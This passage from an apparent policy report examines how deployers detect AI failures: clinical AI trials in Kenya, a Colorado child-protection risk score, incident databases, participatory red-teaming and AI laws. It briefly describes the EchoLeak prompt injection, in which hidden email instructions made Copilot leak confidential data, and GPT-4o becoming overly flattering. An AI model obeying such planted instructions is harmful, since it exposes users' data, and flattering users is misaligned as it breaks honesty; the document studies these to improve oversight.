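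Two weeks is also too short to observe some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart problem that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the baby home and he had seemed well for 14 days, the trial would probably not have counted this as a failure.

### A risk score for child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score at a child-protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they chose about 30%. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and used neither the child's race nor the new allegation.

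From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly split the households of 4,681 children into two halves, and teams could see the score for only one half. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The workers did not have to follow the score or even look at it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured success with hospital records from the whole state rather than the agency's own records, because an agency finds more abuse where it investigates more. Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index that combined six measures, including injuries and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant. The share of children with extremely high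 values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

All six measures moved in the right direction. A technical problem hid the score in 11% of the score group's cases, and those children did no better than the control group, which makes it more likely that the score caused the improvement.

The teams shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The law ruled out a third group in which the score alone decided, because the agency must investigate some children with low scores, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how an automatic rule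 would have performed, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the rule and treated groups more equally.

The results by race are striking but uncertain, because the groups were small. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. When teams had the score, the rates were similar, and the researchers found no sign of more harm to the Black children whom teams no longer investigated. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. One child is more than 4% of a group that small. Siblings also share a decision, so 23 children may represent only about ten families.

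The gap in hospital-measured harm between Black children and others also seemed to shrink, as did the gaps for Hispanic children, girls and children from poor families, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills withdrew a highly significant combined result, reported in an earlier version of the paper, after finding an error in how their statistical software calculated it. The experiment doesn't support the fear that the score would widen racial gaps, but a county with more Black families would need to repeat the experiment before relying on the improvement.

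### Whom the studies leave out

Trials can miss rare harms. Reviewers in the second Kenyan trial traced no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean roughly 250 serious harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Monitoring after the trial is the only realistic way to find such harms, and someone has to review each report to judge whether the tool contributed.

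Only 136 patients in the trial were over 55. At the average failure rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to tell whether the tool helps older people.

Spillovers between the groups with and without the tool can distort a trial's results. Officers who use the tool can pass on what it has taught them to colleagues in the same clinic, which makes the two groups more alike. Competition for staff makes them less alike. If the clinic in Ohio ran half of its messages through the filter and the nurse read flagged messages first, everyone else would wait longer, and the delay in the unfiltered half would wrongly appear as a benefit of the filter. Assigning whole clinics to use the tool or not avoids both problems but requires many clinics. Grimon and Mills checked whether the score had drawn resources away from the control group and found no sign of it, though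 their estimates were imprecise.

**Consent.** Agweyu and colleagues asked patients for written consent. They excluded people who needed emergency treatment, people whose mental state prevented them from consenting, and people they could not contact afterwards. Bad advice could be especially dangerous for these patients. Families that the Colorado agency does not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they can't agree to take part in a trial. An ethics committee can allow such a study without individual consent, but its judgement about the risk then matters more.

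Studies of real use can miss some people's outcomes. In the first Kenyan study, Penda reached only 39% of patients by phone. The small difference between the groups in how patients felt would disappear if, among those Penda didn't reach, the AI group did worse by a third of a percentage point. Patients' answers can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the pills they wanted. Hospital records can also miss people, such as injured children whose parents avoid doctors.

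### Is it wrong to withhold a useful tool?

During Penda's 2025 rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer in the silent group, and later died. AI Consult produced several red warnings calling for closer heart and lung checks, but the officer could not see them. Korom and colleagues judge that seeing the warnings might have prevented the death.

Delay can do more harm where there are few clinicians. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries, so a clinical officer often has no senior colleague to ask. If the first study's results hold, giving AI Consult to every officer at Penda would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year. The model costs about four US cents per patient. On this view, another year of testing would leave patients exposed to avoidable mistakes, while waiting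 would do much less harm to patients in a richer country with a specialist nearby.

But an infant in the group that had the tool died during the same rollout. The infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult recommended oxygen. Red warnings did not yet appear reliably on officers' screens, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the ones for this infant. If Penda had given everyone the tool on the first day, twice as many officers and their patients would have been exposed to that fault. The figure of 29,000 visits is also an estimate based on notes, and the later trial did not confirm that patients did better.

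Scarcity also makes a bad tool more dangerous. A clinic with one tired officer has nobody else to catch unsafe advice, and a patient who gets worse may live far from a hospital. Scarcity is therefore a reason to test quickly and on a large scale, but not to accept weaker evidence. A health service that can't equip all its clinics at once can draw lots to decide which get the tool first. Nobody then waits because of the trial, and the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group.

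A senior clinician could also make silent running safer by checking the most dangerous hidden warnings as they arrive and phoning the clinic. This would weaken the comparison slightly, because some control patients would benefit from the tool. Clinicians' time is also scarce, and about 40% of visits in Penda's silent group ended with a red warning, so the clinician could check only a small share of these warnings. But clinicians at Penda's call centres already phone some severely ill patients the day after a visit, and a warning about chest pain could go to these clinicians at once.

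## Who finds the failures that analysts miss?

A trial or a monitoring programme covers one deployer's system. To learn from failures elsewhere, analysts use public collections of AI incidents, which include problems that experts tend to overlook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list in their models' documentation, the risks that researchers describe, and the harms in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use accounts for 22% of the recorded harms, but only 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. The incident records have gaps too. Overreliance and loss of human agency account for 7% of the researchers' risks and 2% of the recorded harms, perhaps because journalists don't report it when someone gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers.

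### How the collections count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on contributors, who send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Human editors group these into incidents, which they define as alleged harms or near harms that implicate an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named people had supplied 84% of the submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific contributor described searching for more articles about an incident until the articles added nothing new or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

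The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on software. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The monitor defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which differs from the engineers' definition. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a death and a lawsuit over it months later may count as two incidents.

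A third collection, AIAAIC, covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as AI incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that AIAAIC's classification of harms includes people who never used the system, whom technical lists often leave out.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases in those entries rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries covered large numbers of users or chatbots. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one event remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

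They then estimated separately, from usage data, that about 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations went wrong in this way in 2024, and about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of failures rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to 33%. Even a complete count of incidents would have shown only the rise. The fall is uncertain, though, because the researchers took OpenAI's figures for its own models' answers in "challenging" conversations and applied them to every chatbot and every conversation about self-harm.

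### Whose harms go unrecorded

Before a harm appears in a collection, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the collection and fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues treat these six steps as filters and argue that the biases at each one multiply. Suppose harms to wealthy English speakers get past each filter 80% of the time, and harms to poor people with limited English 50% of the time. The collection would then contain 26% of the first group's cases and 1.6% of the second's. If both groups suffered harm equally often, it would contain about 17 times as many cases from the first group.

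The case of the woman in Ohio would probably be lost at the second filter. She would think she had misread a date, and the clinic's records would show a correct message and a missed appointment. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. None of these people has the resources to challenge it and no journalist reports it, so the lender may eventually replace the model without anyone having named the problem.

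Organisations can also hide a failure by denying it. Popchanovska and colleagues studied the reported responses to incidents in all three collections. They argue that denial delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, and that it can prolong the harm.

### What two large studies can show

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They merged the three collections into 9,001 incidents and compared them with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A language model assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk and identified the organisations responsible. On a sample of 100 incidents, it agreed closely with a human coder (kappa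 of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings before and after the incident. For half of these, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk in either period. The share with no disclosure was 33% for system failures, such as false information and security weaknesses, and 98% for damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. It was 41% when the incident harmed individuals or organisations, 53% when it harmed groups and 78% when it harmed society as a whole. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

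The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. That is less of an improvement than it seems, because a company can warn of discrimination in general without mentioning anyone it has harmed. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the product, technology or harm involved.

These figures don't measure how often AI causes harm. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the collections over-represent large companies that the English-language press covers. The comparison also leaves out public agencies and private companies such as OpenAI, because they don't make these filings.

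In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers ran a pilot, independently coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor, and then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

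| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable deployment, design or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model error or unreliability | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common harm to individual children was to their dignity or identity, with 475 incidents, 316 of which the researchers coded as sexualisation. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what people report. Fake nude images that circulate in a school attract police and journalists, while a child's growing dependence on a companion app may go unnoticed for years. The codebook also had codes for stigmatising and marginalising an individual child, but no incident received either. Even though coders could record only one individual harm per incident, it is hard to believe that no child was stigmatised or marginalised.

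Public reports can also mislead coders about causes. Jiao and colleagues attribute the Kenwood gun alert mainly to unreliable software and say there was no human confirmation step. But school safety officials had reviewed and cancelled the alert before police arrived. An analyst who relied on this entry might recommend adding a check that already existed.

### Reconstructing a single incident

Finding the cause of a failure usually requires records that journalists never see. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose looking for three kinds of cause. *System factors* include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the *scaffolding* (the code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent received. *Cognitive errors* are observable mistakes in noticing, interpreting,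 deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The clinic could use this framework to investigate the booking agent that cancelled a blood test and never rebooked it:

| Kind of cause | What may have happened | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding allowed a cancellation before a new booking was confirmed | Code and a log of changes to it |
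| Contextual | The calendar sent an old list of free times | The calendar's reply and the time it arrived |
| Cognitive | The agent never restored the original appointment | The agent's actions and written reasoning |

These records may not last long enough. Companies delete them because they contain private messages. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days. A patient whose blood test was six weeks away might discover the problem only after the records had been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping them longer when an agent does risky work. The clinic could keep its own records until some weeks after each appointment.

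Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate why records are needed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different fixes.

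Even full records may not show why an AI system failed. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, and OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about why an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o too flattering. Ezell and colleagues also did not test whether two investigators using their framework would identify the same causes.

Logs can't show what a person understood, either. Only the patient in Ohio could explain how she had read the date.

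### What patients report and staff leave out

The clearest evidence that affected people notice different failures comes from hospital care rather than AI. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, compared 5,265 patient complaints with 81,077 staff incident reports from five years at a large London hospital. Patients described greater harm than staff did in 60% of the 446 events that both had reported. Of the 78 events that patients said had led to major harm or death, staff had recorded 69% as near misses or as causing little or no harm.

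The complaints also described 582 related problems that staff had not reported. Staff reported about 125 that the patients had not, judging by the size of the paper's coding samples. In 46% of the events that both groups reported, their accounts conflicted about why the problem occurred, and in another 26% the accounts complemented each other.

Van Dael and colleagues did not establish who was right, and a patient who complains may blame staff unfairly. The shared events were also unusually serious, and they came only from people who had managed to complain. But the hospital already held both sets of records, so it could have learned about many of these problems without recruiting anyone. A deployer could similarly compare complaints with its AI system's logs.

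There is less evidence for AI. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) cites studies in which ordinary users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This difference in judgement matters, but it does not show that the targeted people would find more failures.

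The public also misses some failures. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States scenarios based on real incidents. Eight experts had already agreed which failures each scenario illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a model's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of earlier ones, such as problems with how developers had collected their data. An analysis therefore still needs someone who knows how the developer built the system.

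### Workshops, red teams and shared decisions

Interviews and workshops let analysts ask about problems that nobody has complained about. In a health-care study, *Using a multi-method, user centred, prospective hazard analysis to assess care quality*, researchers interviewed patients and staff, observed the work and mapped the steps of care. They identified seven points where quality or safety might suffer, including patients' knowledge of the programme for supporting them after discharge. Patients had helped to find these points, but for the final assessment the researchers surveyed only staff about what worked well and badly there.

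In community red teaming, people try to make a model produce the kind of harm that their own group faces. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many people there regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants drew on their experience of discrimination to work out how to expose bias in language models. The researchers had no comparison group of experts, so they could not tell whether these participants found anything that a professional team would have missed.

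Even people who are not directly affected may notice that an analysis leaves others out. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested a tool that suggests past incidents relevant to a new AI product. The tool recorded a product's intended users but not the other people it might harm. The 21 participants were all familiar with AI and included graduate students and researchers. Some asked for the tool to cover vulnerable groups beyond the users, and Tang, Zhang and Huang added an entry that separates the general public from groups such as children, older people and marginalised communities.

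The recorded groups had little influence on the results. In the retrained tool, a match on vulnerable groups had less than a quarter of the weight of a match on deployment setting, and ranked 15th of 21 features. The tool learned these weights from GPT-4o's ratings of which incidents were relevant. GPT-4o also judged the final results, and rated the expanded tool's suggestions above those of a simple text comparison 91.4% of the time, up from 86.2% for the original tool. But Tang and colleagues also changed the judging criteria, so the increase doesn't show that the new entries improved the suggestions.

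A further step is to share authority with affected people, for example by giving them a vote on whether to launch a system or how to repair the harm it causes. According to *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), few methods for assessing AI harm involve affected people in deciding how to respond. Nobody appears to have tested whether sharing these decisions makes an AI system safer.

### Is participation worth the cost?

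Participation can burden the people it is supposed to protect. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although they also gained a sense of agency. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or $15 to $19 an hour. Tang and colleagues paid $20 an hour for work that did not expose participants to insults about their own group. Inside companies, this work may bring no extra pay. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes research in which employers treated AI ethics duties as low-status chores and often gave them to women or other under-represented staff.

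A deployer can reduce the burden by paying participants as it would pay a consultant, letting them stop at any time, and reading the complaints it already has before asking for more. Kim and colleagues also warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. This protected them, but it also excluded some of the people whom discrimination may have hurt most.

Critics also point out that a few volunteers can't represent a community. Kim and colleagues recruited through two online platforms, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing of AI systems is still in English. This is a strong objection to using a panel to estimate how common a problem is, but one person can be enough to reveal that it exists. If 5% of the clinic's patients write the day first, a random panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that to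 95% would take 59 people, so it would be cheaper to invite two patients who grew up abroad.

Consultation is harder to defend when the people consulted have no power. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that affected communities' views are often absent or tokenised, and that current methods lack clear ways to include them. A company can hold a workshop, publicise it and launch the product unchanged. Defenders of consultation can reply that a hazard on a list is at least harder to ignore, and that a deployer remains responsible for its decisions whoever sits on the panel. A panel with a veto could also block a tool that helps patients it does not represent. The clinic could instead give the panel limited power by promising a written answer to every hazard the panel raises, and letting the panel delay the launch until it has the answers.

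The case for involving affected people in AI safety rests mainly on hospital complaints, small studies without expert comparison groups, and the reasonable idea that people know their own lives. Broccia and colleagues tried Fairness Hazard Analysis on recruitment, but involved only people on the employer's side. A direct test would have two teams list possible failures, with affected people on only one team, and compare both lists with the failures that followed. It would also have to include interviews with people who never complained, because official complaints would omit many of the failures that participation is supposed to find. At the clinic, a receptionist could phone ten patients a month who had missed a blood test and ask which day they thought the test was.

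## What do laws and standards require?

Few AI-specific laws yet require deployers to look for failures. As of December 2026, the European Union has enacted detailed duties but postponed the most important ones. The US federal government has narrowed the rules for its own agencies, and Colorado repealed a broad law before it took effect. General laws on negligence, discrimination and medical devices still apply.

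### The EU's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, welfare benefits, credit and policing, or AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law had just postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The dates below come from the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

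| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | In force, but weakened in July 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
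| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | Due by 2 August 2030 |

The duties apply to older systems in private hands only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. An employer could therefore keep using hiring software that it installed in November 2027 without the duties ever applying, and the supplier would have a reason to avoid a significant redesign, even one that made the software fairer.

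**Risk management.** *Article 9*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the current text of this duty. A provider, roughly what engineers call the developer, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. It must remove risks through design where it can, control the rest, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as the intended use. The Act's definition of misuse includes predictable human behaviour and interaction with other systems, so a provider can't dismiss a predictable mistake because the manual forbids it.

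Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design, development or technical information. If a nurse gets too many alerts, that is partly a design problem, but the provider can't control whether her clinic cuts her hours.

Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. The article doesn't list those groups or require a separate error rate for each. Measuring a gap between ethnic groups, for example, requires data on ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. The 2026 amendments make such testing easier by letting more providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the protected data and delete it afterwards. The amendments allow deployers to look for bias in this way but don't require them to.

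The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. When a system identifies someone from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border control from that requirement if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match by the police can put an innocent person in jail.

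The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. They must send the results to a regulator. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this, although hiring software counts as high-risk. The article doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected.

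**Incident reports.** Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

It is unclear whether this duty already applies. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said it would apply from August 2026, and the later amendments did not expressly postpone Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until then. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank,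 still lists the guidance as a draft.

If the clinic were in Lisbon instead of Ohio, its emergency filter would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for emergency triage. The appointment chatbot probably would not be, so the clinic would have no duty under these articles to foresee that it could misread a date or to report the bleed, even though the mistake could put a patient in hospital.

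### What remains of US federal policy

Following President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to federal agencies. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and most had to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. They had to mark the uses that affected people's rights or safety and report the risks, including "risks of inequitable outcomes". For uses that affected rights, agencies also had to look for discrimination, reduce it, and consult affected groups, including underserved communities.

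President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, together with Executive Order 13985, which had defined underserved communities. In April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

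Before an agency uses such a system, it must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. If the agency can't see the supplier's code or data, it can query the system and study the answers. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why it would increase risk or obstruct critical work.

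Agencies must therefore still do much of the testing and consider effects on civil rights, but they no longer have specific duties to look for unequal results and consult underserved communities. An agency could test a model like the one that predicted patients' costs, find it accurate and never compare how sick the selected patients were. Another order, of April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that, like that model, have unequal effects without discriminatory intent.

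None of these memoranda binds a private clinic or a county school system. States can pass laws that do, and Colorado was the first to try this with a comprehensive law.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out annual impact assessments. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) write in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the change followed complaints from industry and the federal government that the first law was too prescriptive.

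DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that Colorado has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that it has also dropped the annual assessments. The new law requires companies to disclose and document their use of automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and it gives those consumers certain rights. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

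Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must finalise the detailed disclosure rules by that date. Disclosure helps a rejected applicant who suspects a mistake and has time to pursue it, but it does less for one who doesn't know what a fair result would have looked like, because the company no longer has to check for unfairness itself.

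### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible, *map* means describing the system's purpose and the people it affects, *measure* means testing, and *manage* means acting on the results. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics.

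A company can adopt the framework without ever analysing a particular product. Khlaaf warns against confusing risk management, which is an organisation's continuing process for handling all its risks, with risk assessment, which systematically identifies and evaluates the risks of one system. A hospital that says it follows the NIST framework may have good committees but no list of the ways its sepsis alarm could fail.

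The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, guides an organisation through assessing the effects of one AI system. The organisation describes the system, its data, its model, where people will use it and everyone it could affect. It then records likely benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse, and what it will do about them. The standard also covers when to repeat the assessment and who should approve it. Because the standard is guidance, an organisation can leave out the difficult parts.

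*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (UK Government, 2025) covers failures that seem too ordinary to plan for. Government communications staff wrote it while introducing Assist, a writing tool that more than 200 public organisations have used. They had few past incidents to learn from, so they invented short stories about well-meaning employees and traced how each small decision could lead to harm.

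In one story, a manager called Sarah uses AI to score job applications. Her employer requires her to check the scores but makes the training optional. The scores come with plausible reasons, and she assumes her employer wouldn't supply an unreliable tool, so she leaves the scores unchanged and doesn't ask a colleague for a second opinion. If every manager does the same, any bias in the software passes uncorrected into hiring decisions. The employer could address this without changing the model, for example by making the training compulsory before anyone gets access.

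The toolkit sorts such risks into six categories so that a team doesn't consider only the ones in the news. The clinic's staff could use the method in an afternoon by asking what a busy receptionist, a new nurse or a patient in a hurry would plausibly do with the chatbot. Invented stories can't show how often a failure happens. The staff would also still need a patient in the room to think of the date.

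### Can people do the oversight that laws demand?

Both M-25-21 and the EU's Act rely on human oversight. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan's School of Information, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it, and that official then gets blamed for failures instead of the people who chose the tool.

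Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

The trials with physicians support the first part of his argument. The EU's requirement that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias may not help much, because bad advice lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores despite their training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also criticises the Act for placing this duty mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on workloads and other conditions that deployers control.

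The UK Government likewise considers a human check insufficient unless the person has enough time, expertise and authority. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. The most striking evidence in the Government's toolkit, that 90% of judges' overrides introduced more bias, appears to misreport this study.

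Defenders of human oversight can cite that 10%, as well as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Michigan's automatic fraud findings show the danger of leaving people out altogether. A person can also listen to an explanation that the software has no field for, and someone who is wrongly accused needs an official with the power to withdraw the accusation.

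These replies show that oversight can work, but they don't answer Green's objection to counting a person's presence as a safeguard before anyone has tested it. He doesn't propose leaving everything to software. The test need not be expensive. The clinic could slip 50 wrong drafts among the messages its nurse reviews, and remove any she approves before they reach a patient. If she caught 20, her true catch rate would probably be between 28% and 54%, and no regulator should accept a review with that rate as the main protection against a dangerous answer.

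### Do required assessments get done, and do they change anything?

Two studies suggest that many organisations don't complete required paperwork. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how US agencies had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements from public information, and nearly half of the agencies had not published the required list of AI uses. Some agencies may have done work that they did not publish.

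New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer whose audit has unfavourable results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published results may be better than average. In Colorado, the phrase "materially influence" may give employers similar discretion over whether the law applies.

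New York's audit rule doesn't require an employer to change anything if its published audit shows a large gap between groups, though the employer could still face a discrimination claim. Organisations can also ignore a completed assessment. In 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at Australia's social services department advised that its method of averaging income was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead. Amsterdam set a better precedent when it stopped using its welfare model after bad pilot results, but the city had chosen to run that pilot and had set its own aims for it.

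Critics of these duties argue that they cost more than the harm they prevent. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Human oversight would cost the user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Over five years, the total is €34,000 to €54,500 per system. If each harm costs €300,000, the duties pay for themselves only if they prevent one in 11% to 18% of systems, and many systems would never have caused one.

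Small suppliers find compliance harder to afford. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000. A large company can spread that over many products, but a small one might give up a useful product that a clinic has no alternative to. If the tool works, delay also harms the people it would have helped.

The calculation ignores the fact that the supplier pays for an assessment, while a claimant or a patient usually bears the losses if there isn't one, and often can't recover them. One bad system can also harm hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did, so an average over all systems is a poor guide to rare disasters. Nobody has measured how much harm the EU's high-risk duties prevent, and because the duties have been postponed, nobody can for at least another year.

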